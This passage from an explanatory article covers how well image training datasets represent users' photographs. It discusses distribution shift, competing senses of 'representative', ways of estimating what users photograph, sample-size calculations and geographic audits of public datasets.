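# Representativeness of training data: matching an image dataset to what a model's users see

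## What "representative" means for an image dataset

A computer vision model is a program that takes in an image and returns a description of it, such as the label "stove", a box around each pedestrian, or a caption. Developers fit the model to a training dataset of anywhere from a few thousand to several billion images with labels or captions, rather than writing out its rules themselves. In the loosest sense, the dataset is representative if it can stand in for the images that the model's users will later send. Defining the term more precisely is harder, because it has carried several meanings for more than a century, and two of them call for opposite choices about what to include in a dataset.

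### How accuracy depends on the training images

The model is a neural network, a chain of calculations with millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. For each training image, the network assigns a probability to every possible label. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the right answer, and an algorithm shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the network responds to whatever visual patterns lowered the loss on those images. For a stove, these patterns include burners and knobs, but also fitted cupboards if nearly every stove in the dataset stands between two of them. Because the algorithm lowers the average loss over all the images, a pattern that appears in 40,000 of them influences the network far more than one that appears in forty.

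CLIP is a family of models that learn from web images and their captions. Its accuracy on a concept correlates strongly with how often the concept occurs in the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) extends this finding to pairs of concepts. It uses pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. On synthetic images that combine two concepts, CLIP identified the same broom less accurately when the other concept was one not usually found with brooms. Including many brooms in a dataset therefore does not guarantee that the model will recognise a broom in an unusual setting.

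Developers normally check a model by holding back part of the dataset and measuring accuracy on it. This can reveal that a network has only memorised its training images, but not that the collection has gaps, because the held-back images come from the same source and have the same gaps. In a talk abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kate Saenko gave the example of a pedestrian detector that learns from pictures of people on the sidewalk and could then fail on jaywalkers. The held-back images would contain no jaywalkers either, so the test would miss this failure.

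The running example from here on is an invented app that names household objects in phone photographs. Its developers trained it on 100,000 public images, of which 74% come from region A, 22% from region B and 4% from region C. Of its users, 30% live in A, 40% in B and 30% in C. If users in all regions send equally many photographs, a complete failure in region C would lower accuracy by at most four percentage points on the held-back test, but by up to thirty points among users.

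### Distribution shift

The relative frequency of every kind of image in a collection is its distribution, and distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training and the one in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that lower accuracy, treat both distributions as mixtures of domains, where a domain might be a hospital, a wildlife camera or a region:

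P_train = Σ q_d(train) · P_d  and  P_test = Σ q_d(test) · P_d

Here P_d describes the images that domain d produces, and q_d is that domain's share of the mixture. Sometimes the domains in use are missing from training, as when a tumour detector is used at a hospital that supplied none of its training slides. Sometimes every domain is present and only the shares change. Even then the damage can be large. A model that sorted satellite images by land use got 55.3% right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, though its training data included both. Region C of the app, at 4%, falls between these two cases. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a domain can be technically present but at a very low frequency.

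When assembling photographs of objects, it is useful to distinguish differences in how things look from differences in how often they appear. *GeoDE* (2023), a dataset of objects from several world regions, has one- and two-burner stoves alongside four-burner ones in Africa, East Asia and Southeast Asia. A model that has learned to recognise stoves by four burners in a worktop will struggle with a single burner on a table. The surroundings can differ too. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) attributed some of the errors of public recognition systems to toothbrushes outside bathrooms. As for frequency, railway stations are common in photographs from Asia, and baseball stadiums in photographs from the United States. A model trained on photographs in which stations are rare will predict "station" too seldom where they are common, even if the stations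 look like those in its training data.

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, put both into one formula. They divided each image into a foreground object and a background, and assumed as a simplification that the two are independent once the label is fixed:

P(image, label) = P × P(object | label) × P(label)

Each of the three factors can change between places. To measure the effect of the last one, the proportions of each category, they trained a standard network on American photographs from Flickr and tested it on Asian ones. Accuracy on scenes was 56.4% for American photographs and 36.3% for Asian ones, a drop of 20.1 points; on objects the drop was 19.4. They then balanced the collection by cutting it to 200 to 300 images per category and repeated the test. The drops shrank to 12.9 and 15.4 points, which suggests that proportions account for about a third of the gap on scenes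 and a fifth of the gap on objects, and appearance for the rest. The split is rough, since the balanced version was also smaller and lacked about a quarter of the categories, but it suggests that adjusting a dataset's proportions would close only part of the gap.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as a change in how common each label is, while what each label's images look like stays constant. Across continents, the images' appearance changes too, so corrections that assume pure label shift will account for only part of the difference.

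Larger models still have this problem. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which handle images and text together, on concepts at two levels of difficulty. No model reached 80% recognition on the easier level or 60% on the harder one. Benchmarks like this select difficult cases, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would encounter such failures.

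### A word with too many meanings

The argument over "representative" began with surveys of people. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed studying part of a population instead of counting all of it. He thought a good sample should be selected by a rational procedure that left no room for anyone's preference, and should be a miniature of the whole. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Kino Zhao, 2020) shows that meeting one of these criteria does not guarantee meeting the other. A fair lottery can by chance draw too many rich people, and a surveyor who picks a sample by hand to match the population on known traits may get the unknown ones wrong. A large sample does not guarantee either criterion. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received 2.4 million replies to its election poll and gave Alfred Landon 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%.

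Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper shifted the meaning of "representative" towards procedure by applying the word to a sampling method rather than to any one sample. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to training sets, so that whether training is representative depends on how the developer selected the examples from a finite population. This definition is attractive, but hardly any public image dataset could meet it, because nobody has taken a random sample of, for example, the world's kitchens. Other fields have moved away from defining the word by procedure. Among the definitions collected in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025), the strictest requires a simple random sample, while a much looser one requires only that the results generalise to the target population.

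The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted the uses of "representative" into six categories in a series of papers in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, added two more from the AI literature. They then reviewed the papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021, 108 from the datasets track of NeurIPS (machine learning) and 32 from ICCV (computer vision). A paper could fall into several categories.

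| Usage | For a collection of kitchen photographs | NeurIPS | ICCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "These are representative kitchens", with no reason given | 9% | 6% |
| Miniature | Gas, electric and charcoal stoves have the same shares as in real kitchens | 14% | 31% |
| Selective forces, absent or present | Nothing favoured some kitchens over others, or the makers admit that something did | 38% | 22% |
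| Typical or ideal case | One photograph shows the usual kitchen | 13% | 13% |
| Coverage | Every relevant sort of kitchen appears | 61% | 84% |
| Reference to a sampling method | The paper explains how the makers chose the photographs | 100% | 94% |
| Copycat (added) | Synthetic images imitate real kitchens | 17% | 16% |
| No notion (added) | The paper is silent on the matter | 2% | 3% |

Nearly all the papers refer to a sampling method. Among the other usages, coverage is by far the most common, especially in the vision papers. Its lead is probably larger than the counts suggest, because some papers in the other rows were saying that their data lacked the property. Most mentions of selective forces were admissions that the sample was skewed. Under "miniature", one paper warns that two thirds of its dataset of European churches came from just four countries. Positive claims to be a miniature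 can also have weak support. A paper on a dataset of animal poses says that the dataset's many rare families reflect to some extent how common the animals are in the wild. Photographs of animals also depend on photographers' tastes, so the claim needs outside evidence.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce the usages to three measurable concepts. *Reflection* means that each kind of image has the same share in the dataset as in the target population, and the test is a distance between the two distributions. *Coverage* means that every relevant kind is present, whatever its share. *Representatives* are single examples that each stand for a subgroup, like the one photograph a catalogue prints for "gas stove", and the test is how far the subgroup's members lie from their example on average. Representatives are useful for summarising a dataset but of little use for training, because the model has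 to learn how stoves vary around the typical one.

One of their measures of coverage is Shannon entropy, C = −Σ s_i log s_i, where s_i is the share of the i-th category. It is highest when all the shares are equal. For the app's training images, with shares of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04, it comes to 0.68 in natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.10 for three regions. Adequate coverage also requires enough images of each kind, but entropy depends only on the shares, so a dataset of three photographs, one per region, gets the maximum.

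Usage has not settled since the survey. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) defines representativeness as coverage of the features that occur most often in a dataset. This definition borrows from both camps, and the standard of comparison is the original dataset. A subset could therefore get a perfect score even if the full dataset did not resemble what a model's users see.

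### Why reflection and coverage conflict

The conflict is mild between the app's three regions. Their user shares of 30, 40 and 30% are already close to equal, so a dataset that matched them would also cover all three. The conflict is greater for objects. If charcoal stoves make up one in 2,000 of the photographs that users send, a perfectly matched dataset of 100,000 images would hold only 50 of them, spread over different makes, angles and lighting. If the developers instead give each of 500 kinds of object 200 images, charcoal stoves become four times as common in training as in use, and some everyday object becomes far rarer. In doubtful cases, the model's guesses would then favor the overrepresented objects. Accuracy measured on such a dataset would also be averaged over a different mix of objects from the one users photograph.

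Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that a training sample chosen to cover unusual cases gave worse predictions than one that mirrored the population when tested on that same population, but better predictions on most other populations tested. They used census records to predict the logarithm of income for 195,665 people in California, drawing samples of 31,306 people from the training records. One sample mirrored the population in age, sex and race. Another, the coverage sample, favoured people whose records had few close neighbours. On other Californians, the mirror sample gave a mean squared error of 0.7915, practically the same as training on all the records (0.7912), while the coverage sample gave 0.8321. When the Californian models were tested on the 49 other states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50 places, and by an average of 4% across all 50.

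This may not fully carry over to images. The experiment used linear regression, where one set of coefficients applies to every group, so a better fit for one group can easily mean a worse fit for another. A large neural network can treat different kinds of image differently, so coverage may well involve a smaller trade-off.

Matching proportions does not always minimise the average error. *Representation Matters* (2021) contains a proof that, when groups differ only in size, the best allocation gives small groups more than their population share of training examples, because extra examples help a group less the more it already has. Suppose the error on a group falls with the square root of its number of examples, and examples from one group do not help with the other. If 90% of users belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2, the average error is lowest when each group's examples are proportional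 to its share raised to the power 2/3, which gives a split of about 81% and 19%. If the average error at that split is set to 100, it is 103 for a proportional 90/10 split and 115 for an equal one. The differences are much larger for the small group, whose error is 188 at the optimum, 257 under the proportional split and 115 under the equal one. A developer who cares only about the average should therefore still give small groups slightly more than their share, and one who cares about the worst-served group should give them much more.

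Real networks do not follow such curves reliably. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes an experiment with eleven equal-sized fine-tuning datasets for each attribute, across which a subgroup's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Existing explanations, including the idea that an under-represented group gains from a larger share, did not reliably account for the changes in accuracy. A larger share for region C is a sensible first thing to try for the app, but its developers would still have to test it.

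### The political sense of the word

Part of the appeal of "representative" comes from outside statistics. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs many meanings together. In politics, a representative stands for others, on one view by being like them, and calling a dataset representative borrows some of the legitimacy of that role. The word then also suggests fairness and inclusion, which matching proportions may not deliver. If region C had 4% of the app's users, a proportional dataset would take 4% of its images from there, and the model might well be least accurate for those users. Some researchers therefore use the word to mean equal representation instead. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji call a dataset "user-representative" when each distinct subgroup of users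 is equally represented.

Judging likeness also requires deciding which traits count. Chasalow and Levy retell a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to found a congress of all humanity. One delegate might represent cattlemen, but also Uruguayans, men with red beards and people sitting in armchairs. In the end, only the world itself can represent everyone. Image datasets have the same problem. A dataset that matches what users see by region may still differ in income, room, lighting or camera. Even if it matches on each of these separately, it may not match on their combinations, which soon outnumber the images.

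The choice of traits can hide a prejudice about who belongs. For *Middletown*, a famous 1929 study, Robert and Helen Lynd looked for a town "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose Muncie, Indiana, partly for its homogeneous population, and left its Black residents out of the results. Newspapers treated the book as a portrait of the nation. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can rarely be used without qualification. That seems right, since someone can check a more specific claim, such as "representative of the app's users in region and room type, by share."

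### Diversity as something to measure

Dataset makers often say "diverse" when they mean coverage, and the word is similarly vague. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Of 21 datasets sampled from the real world, 13 lacked information on who captured the data, where and when. Many makers equated size with variety. In 48.5% of cases, makers evaluated the dataset by a model's performance, which can rise because the model has found a shortcut in the data.

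Zhao and colleagues take their remedy from measurement theory in the social sciences. A dataset's makers should first define the kind of diversity they want, then choose indicators for it, and then check that the indicators are consistent and capture what was defined. The choice of indicators matters even for a plain word like "weather". Of two datasets described as having diverse weather, one sorts it into nine categories and the other into three. Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million images described as geographically diverse, has well-defined indicators, so Zhao and colleagues could find specific faults in it that they couldn't have found if it were only called "diverse". Software inferred each image's country from its caption, so "Georgia" might be a state or a nation, and a country label ignores differences within the country.

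Definitions and checks slow collection down, and for common things, a larger dataset will probably be more varied anyway. Relying on size alone would be risky for the app, since ten times as many images from the same sources would presumably still be 74% from region A.

### Representative of what?

A claim that an image dataset is representative has to say what it represents, and there are several candidates. The *visual experience* of the app's users is everything they see at home, all day, in any light. Only a small part of it reaches the model. The *user images* are the photographs they take and send, which depend on their habits and needs. People rarely photograph an object they can already name, so the kettle they use every morning may hardly appear, while an odd attachment from the back of a drawer appears often. The *dataset* is separate from both and has its own history. *Measuring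 Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes the dataset from the data source it was built from, such as a photo-sharing site.

A dataset may represent its source perfectly and still not represent the model's users. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a work on skin-cancer detection, states more generally that a flawless sample of one population gives no information about how a model will perform on another. For the model to be accurate in use, the dataset should match the images users submit, since those are what the model has to name. Users' visual experience still matters as a check on those images, because users may have stopped photographing whatever the app kept getting wrong.

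Even the split of 30, 40 and 30% describes the app's users rather than their images. If people in region B each send twice as many photographs as people in A and C, region B supplies 57% of the images, and A and C supply about 21% each.

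## Finding out what images users encounter

Developers should describe their users' images before they look closely at any training data. If they start from a dataset, they tend to borrow its categories and miss whatever those categories leave out. VizWiz-Classification, for example, contains 8,900 photographs that blind people took with a phone app to get answers to visual questions. Its labels come from 200 categories in ImageNet, a public dataset of web photographs. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, note that these categories include no assistive objects, such as guide canes. The labels therefore can't show how often blind people photograph such objects.

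### Web photographs as a stand-in for user images

Web photographs are plentiful, but they may not represent the images users take. Massiceti and colleagues tested this for blind and low-vision people with 25 versions of CLIP, whose training sets ranged from 80 million to 3.8 billion images. In this zero-shot test, the model received the names of the possible objects, with no example images, and picked the name that best fitted each picture. The user images came from VizWiz-Classification and from ORBIT, a set of phone videos that 67 blind and low-vision people made of 486 objects. On average, CLIP scored 15 percentage points lower on these than on two collections of web photographs. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

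The researchers traced the gap to the objects pictured, the image quality and the words used for the objects. When an object appeared alone, CLIP recognised 58.9% of everyday objects but only 41.8% of assistive ones, such as Braille note-takers. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%. Assistive objects appear 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones in the captions of three datasets that hold hundreds of millions to billions of images from web pages. Larger training sets raised accuracy on both kinds of object, but the difference in accuracy stayed about the same.

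Other things being equal, bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points in ORBIT and 8 in VizWiz. When something blocked the view of the object, accuracy fell by 9 points in ORBIT and 14 in VizWiz. Blind people often describe things by touch, but CLIP was 7.1 points less accurate when a description gave an object's material ("plastic cup") than when it gave the colour ("yellow mug").

Giving CLIP five example images per object fixed part of the problem. In this few-shot method, CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The method averages the five embeddings for each object and assigns a new picture to the object with the nearest average. For objects shown alone, the gap between everyday and assistive objects shrank from 17.1 points to 2.1. In clutter, which is closer to real use, the gap was still 14.6 points, and even 40 examples per object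 did not close it. The method also requires developers to know which objects need examples, which they can only learn from users.

Newer models are more accurate, but they still make more mistakes on poor-quality photographs. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four vision-language models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products in photographs without flaws, 75% in photographs with blur, bad framing, rotation or similar problems, and 69% in photographs with several of these problems at once.

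### Describing the target

The target distribution is how often each kind of image occurs among user images. To estimate it, developers first have to specify whose images count, where and on what devices people take them, and what people want from the model.

The user's task is easy to forget because it isn't visible in the image. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o and tracked its use for two weeks. The app first described each photograph in one sentence, and 91.8% of these descriptions contained no errors. But about 22% of its answers to follow-up questions contained false information, as did 34.6% of its answers about text and graphics. Some of these answers gave the wrong medicine dose, such as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. The same photograph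 of a pill bottle can therefore be easy or hard depending on the question, so a description of the user images should record the users' questions as well as their photographs.

Developers next choose a sampling frame, the list or source from which they draw their sample. Images outside the frame cannot enter the sample, however large it is.

| Item | The app's choice | What the choice leaves out |
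|---|---|---|
| Users | Everyone who sent a photograph in the past year | People who gave up on the app before that |
| Places | Homes in regions A, B and C | Shops, workplaces, other regions |
| Devices | Any phone that runs the app | Phones too old to run it |
| Task | Naming one object | Reading labels, finding lost things |
| Frame | Stored photographs of users who consented | Users who refused, photographs already deleted |
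| Draw | Random users, one random photograph from each | Variety within one user's photographs |

The right-hand column deserves as much care as the middle one, because no later calculation can recover what the sampling frame omits. A full year is a sensible sampling period because scenes change with the seasons.

Because the draw takes one photograph per user, the unweighted result describes the average user. To describe the full set of images users submit, the developers have to weight each photograph by how many photographs its sender submitted during the year.

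### What each source of images misses

Usage logs are the most direct source because they contain the images the model received. Their main weakness is that people stop photographing things the product fails on. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two reading aids for blind people, Seeing AI and OrCam, read 100% of the words in printed material such as magazines but only 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Someone who gets that result a few times has good reason to ask a person instead. The log would then contain few pill bottles, and the developers might conclude that their users have little interest in them.

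Users divide visual tasks between AI tools and human helpers. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI tools, and half also used a remote service with sighted helpers at least weekly to identify products. About two thirds said they would most often use AI to read a food label, and more than half would use only AI when privacy mattered most. An AI company's log and a helper service's log would therefore record different visual needs for the same people.

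Developers can look for the missing scenes by interviewing people who have stopped using the product, asking current users what they no longer bother to photograph, and examining photographs from new users' first week, before they have learned what fails. New users also test the product on things they could name themselves, so their photographs can reveal missing kinds of image but don't reliably show how common each kind is.

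Cleaning also removes images from logs. According to Garg and colleagues, researchers often treat blind people's low-quality photographs as edge cases and exclude them from analysis or leave them for future work. But in an earlier study of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages, only 46% were legible. If half of all product photographs were flawed, GPT-4.1's accuracy for users would be about 87%, but measuring it on a sample without the flawed ones would give 98%.

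Opt-in donations, in which volunteers share their images and often add notes, can show why someone took a photograph. The two-week study of 20 people is a careful example, with 551 entries and a short survey after each use. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues acknowledge that all the participants were experienced users, that knowing about the recording may have changed what they did, and that some were travelling because the study ran from October to December. Participation was also uneven. Each person made between 5 and 62 entries, and the five most active people supplied 43% of the total, so one person's hobby, such as the clay sculptures one participant often asked about, can look like a common need.

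Commissioned photographs can come from homes where nobody has the app, but people photograph what they are asked to, and the instructions influence how they do it. ORBIT's participants had to hold the phone close to the object and then move back, so its badly framed pictures are mostly close-ups. Massiceti and colleagues found that CLIP did better on these than on the well-framed ones. In VizWiz, where people photographed things for their own purposes, bad framing lowered accuracy. The researchers call both collections "highly representative" of blind users' data, but ORBIT's framing can't be. Commissioning photographs for training also raises questions of pay and consent, which belong to a later stage.

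Wearable cameras come closest to recording everything users see, including things they have given up photographing. They still miss what happens when the wearer takes the camera off, probably in bathrooms, in many workplaces and around people who object. The equipment and labelling are expensive, so there are usually few wearers. The proportions are also wrong for an app like this one, since a kettle the wearer uses every day would fill far more of the footage than of the user images. Such recordings are better for finding kinds of scene that the log lacks than for estimating how common each kind is. The exception is a product that runs on glasses. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 29% of respondents used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to identify products, and for those users the recordings and the user images are largely the same.

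### What people upload to AI assistants

Developers without a product have no log to sample, so they may look at what people send to another developer's product. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026), one of the first large-scale accounts, analyses 42,617 Microsoft Copilot conversations and 23,413 ChatGPT conversations that involved images. The Copilot conversations are a random sample from a defined sampling frame, which is rare in this field.

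To protect privacy, the researchers worked without the images. A small language model read each conversation and wrote two summaries of up to 50 words, one on what the user wanted and one on what the assistant needed to do with the image. The model then went through the summaries of 10,000 conversations in batches of 200, revising a list of capabilities until the list stabilized. The final ten were: recognition, knowledge, reading text, writing text, reasoning, data analysis, writing code, processing documents, creating or editing images, and spatial awareness. The model then assigned every conversation a main capability and, where appropriate, a second one. In the Copilot sample, 74% of the conversations needed more than one capability.

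Two people labelled 200 of the conversations by hand to check the model's labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, their labels overlapped with each other's at 0.78 and with the model's at 0.76 and 0.77, so the model's labels matched each person's about as closely as theirs matched each other.

Ye and colleagues then compared this demand with 866 usable image tasks from 253 published benchmarks. For each pair of capabilities, they divided its share of the tasks by its share of the conversations, so a ratio of 1 means the pair is equally common in both. Recognition combined with reasoning, such as working out a circuit from a diagram, had a ratio of 3.12. Knowledge combined with writing was the most common pair, at 8.4% of conversations, but its ratio was only 0.22. Recognition combined with writing code had a ratio of 0.09. Benchmarks may reasonably concentrate on tasks that are hard for models, but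 only three of the 866 tasks tested this last pair, which appeared in about one conversation in 26.

The study is much less informative about what was in the pictures. The summaries come from the conversation, so they include a kitchen in the background only if somebody mentions it. Many uploads also had little to do with the user's surroundings. People often sent screenshots of code or tables to avoid retyping them, and in an audit of 200 conversations, only 30% of the tasks required an image.

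Even the shares of the ten capabilities are uncertain. Two of the study's tables are described as counting main and secondary labels in the Copilot sample, but one gives 7,136 conversations for reading text and the other 3,804. For reasoning, the figures are 2,653 and 8,676. Recognition comes first and knowledge second in both tables, and developers probably shouldn't rely on much beyond that ranking.

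The sampling frames are also narrow. The Copilot conversations date from August and September 2024, soon after the assistant could first handle images, and exclude enterprise, educational and commercial accounts, so much of the use at work and in schools is missing. The ChatGPT conversations, from November 2024 and January 2025, come from 7,676 people, all in the United States and all on desktop computers, which are awkward for taking photos of things around the user. That dataset also doesn't distinguish images that users uploaded from images that ChatGPT made. Partly for this reason, creating and editing images ranked first for ChatGPT but near the bottom for Copilot. The list of ten capabilities seems to apply across assistants, but in different proportions.

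### Volunteers and filtered questions

Several public collections include the images. WildVision and VisionArena come from websites where anyone can chat with vision-language models for free and vote for the better of two answers. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 20,000 conversations and 8,076 votes. The most common subject of the images was entertainment, mainly games, films and television. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) released 230,000 conversations with about 73,000 users in 138 languages.

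These users selected themselves, and Chou and colleagues infer from their languages and questions that most live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science, technology or related fields. Homework and diagrams are common, but the researchers acknowledge that medical images, maps and help for blind people are under-represented. In the larger part of the collection, about 15% of the conversations use pictures from the site's "random image" button. The team also removed images containing human faces, which excludes many ordinary family photographs.

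Even on a single site, what users submit depends on the design of the page. Conversations involved more coding, homework and diagrams when people chatted with one model of their choice, and more jokes, captions and creative writing when they compared two anonymous models. Chou and colleagues suspect that people who chose a model wanted free help with daily tasks. If so, the comparison pages, which produce the rankings, are less representative of everyday use.

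Filtering can change a collection more than self-selection does. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) started with 86,052 questions with images from nine Korean websites and kept 653, or 0.76%, for a benchmark called HAERAE-Vision. The team favoured questions with an accepted answer or many views. An automatic filter then removed almost half, including political, adult, subjective and time-sensitive ones. Next, the team dropped the 87.6% of remaining questions that three strong models already answered well. They also discarded questions for which the image made little difference. After a model had turned the answers into grading checklists, seven annotators rejected 37.2% of what was left.

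These filters make sense for building a hard test, but they changed the mix of questions. Between 0.2% and 14.4% of questions survived, depending on the website, so a question from one site could be 72 times as likely to be included as one from another. The benchmark's 13.9% share of gaming questions is therefore a poor guide to how often Koreans ask about games, and GPT-5's score of 48% does not measure how often it would satisfy them.

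HAERAE-Vision is more useful for showing how people ask. One person sent a picture of a ceiling fitting and asked, "How do I remove this?" When Choi and colleagues rewrote such questions to spell out what the image left implicit, the scores of six models rose by 8 to 22 points. Developers who collect user images should also keep the users' original questions, since rewritten ones would make the task look easier than it is.

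### Counting photographs without collecting them

Photographs of people's homes are private, and many users will not want a company to look at them. Apple has found a way to estimate how common certain photographs are while leaving them on the phone. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains how the company learned what people photograph at popular places, so that it could choose better cover pictures for albums. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost the same whether or not any one person had taken part. The count works as follows:

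1. A model on the phone labels each photograph with categories such as "person" or "sky".
2. If the owner has agreed to share analytics and stores precise locations with photographs, the phone picks one location and category at random, for example Central Park and "person".
3. The phone writes this pair as a long row of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the pair. It then flips each digit with a fixed probability, so that the row no longer reliably reveals the choice.
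4. The phone splits the row into two shares, each of which is meaningless alone, and encrypts them with different keys for two separate servers.
5. Each server adds up its shares and releases the total only if enough phones have contributed. Apple used a group size of 150,000.
6. Combining the two totals gives a noisy count for every pair.

Apple obtained frequencies for 4.5 million pairs in this way, covering 1.5 million locations and 100 categories.

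The flipped digits explain why the method measures sparse regions worst. Suppose N phones take part, n of them report a given pair, and each digit flips with probability p. If T is the noisy total for that pair, the estimate of n and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to flipping, are:

n ≈ (T − Np) / (1 − 2p)  and  standard error = √(Np(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p)

The error depends on the total number of phones taking part, not on n. With 150,000 phones and an invented flipping probability of 5%, it is about 94 phones for every pair. That is 2% of the true count for a famous bridge that 5,000 phones report, but almost twice the true count for a village square that 50 phones report. Apple also had the servers add noise so that it would not have to drop the results of smaller populations. It acknowledges that a single level of precision can't suit every location. Reporting larger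 areas, such as the district instead of the village, would help because n would grow while the noise stayed the same.

The method also has less obvious gaps. Each phone contributes a single pair, so the counts give every owner equal weight, whether they have 20 pictures or 20,000. The categories come from a vision model, which may be less accurate in some regions. If it fails to detect single-burner stoves in region C, the count will make stoves look rare there.

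Private counts may miss rare things. In a later article on the short text prompts people use to create emoji, Apple explains that hundreds of people must use the same term before the company can discover it. Apple planned to extend the approach to Visual Intelligence, a feature that answers questions about what the camera sees. The threshold protects people with unusual belongings, but it also hides the items that a developer concerned with coverage most needs to find. Private counts are therefore best for estimating the shares of common scenes, and finding rare ones still requires people who agree to show their photographs.

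### How many images to sample

The size of the sample depends on the question. Suppose the app's developers want to know what share of the user images show a kitchen. To estimate a share s to within a margin e with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / e²

images. If the share is around 30% and the margin is two percentage points, that comes to 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.02², or 2,017 images. A margin of one point would take four times as many. It hardly matters whether users send a million photographs a year or a billion.

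Getting the same precision within each region requires about 2,000 images from each. If region C supplies 21% of the user images, a simple random sample would need roughly 9,500 images to include that many from C. Drawing 2,000 from each region separately requires fewer images, and the results can then be combined by weighting each region by its share of the user images.

If a scene occurs once in 1,000 images, about 3,000 random images are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance of missing it in n images is 0.999 to the power n, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. For the charcoal stoves that appear in one in 2,000 photographs, about 6,000 images are needed. A single sighting is not enough to estimate how often a scene occurs. After one sighting in 3,000 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 540 to less than one in 100,000.

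Both calculations assume independent images, and photographs by the same person tend to be alike. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per person and ρ measures how similar one person's images are, from 0 for no more than strangers' to 1 for identical. With ten photographs per person and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 2,017 images for the kitchen estimate become about 3,800. (How many images a test of the model's accuracy needs is a separate calculation.)

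Images missing from the sampling frame can create far more uncertainty than sampling error does. Suppose users who send 15% of the images refuse consent, and 30% of the remaining images show a kitchen. If the developers know nothing about the missing images, the share of all user images that show a kitchen could be anywhere from 25.5%, if none of the missing ones do, to 40.5%, if all of them do. That range is 15 points wide, compared with four for the sampling error, and a larger sample of consenting users would not narrow it.

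## Finding out what a public dataset contains

Once developers know roughly what their users photograph, they can look for a public dataset that matches. Most large image datasets don't record where a photograph comes from or which industry it shows, so an auditor has to infer both from whatever accompanies each image before counting how many match.

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues were among the first to try to find out where a public dataset's images came from. They used accompanying text and web metadata to infer a country for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images, a collection of links to freely licensed photographs. More than 32% of these came from the United States, 1% from China and 2% from India. They could locate a smaller share of the images in ImageNet. About 45% of those came from the United States, and the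 percentages for China and India were close to those in Open Images. Shankar and colleagues acknowledged that the images they had located might not be typical of the rest, a weakness that later audits share.

### Four clues to location

Photo coordinates show where the camera was, but many images have none. For *Flickr Africa* (2023), Naggita, LaChance and Xiang searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each of 54 African countries by name. The share of results with usable coordinates ranged from 7% for Rwanda to 26% for Cape Verde. Users can also change or delete coordinates, and software that converts them into a country often fails near borders. Search words were a much less reliable guide to where a photo was taken. Of the photographs with coordinates that came up for "Chad", only 5% were taken in Chad and 55% in the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name.

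A web address shows, at best, where the publisher is. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) points out that an ending such as .uk or .jp does not establish where the content or its contributor comes from, and that .com indicates no country. Classifying images by web address would count a picture of a Moroccan kitchen on a .uk travel site as British.

Captions show which place their writers had in mind. Basu, Bahl and colleagues relied on captions for the most detailed audit so far, *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), because they considered web addresses too noisy and metadata too often missing.

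The remaining clue to where a picture was taken is the picture itself. Basu and colleagues tested GeoCLIP, a model that estimates coordinates from an image. Its estimates fell in the right country for 10% to 60% of images, depending on the subject.

### From caption to country

The caption study covers three datasets of web images with English captions: Re-LAION-2B, DataComp-1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. Basu and colleagues chose 20 common subjects, such as houses, kitchens, roads and hotels, and drew up to a million image-caption pairs per subject from each dataset. The pairs went through four steps:

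1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts the main place name from the caption, or answers "no" if there is none.
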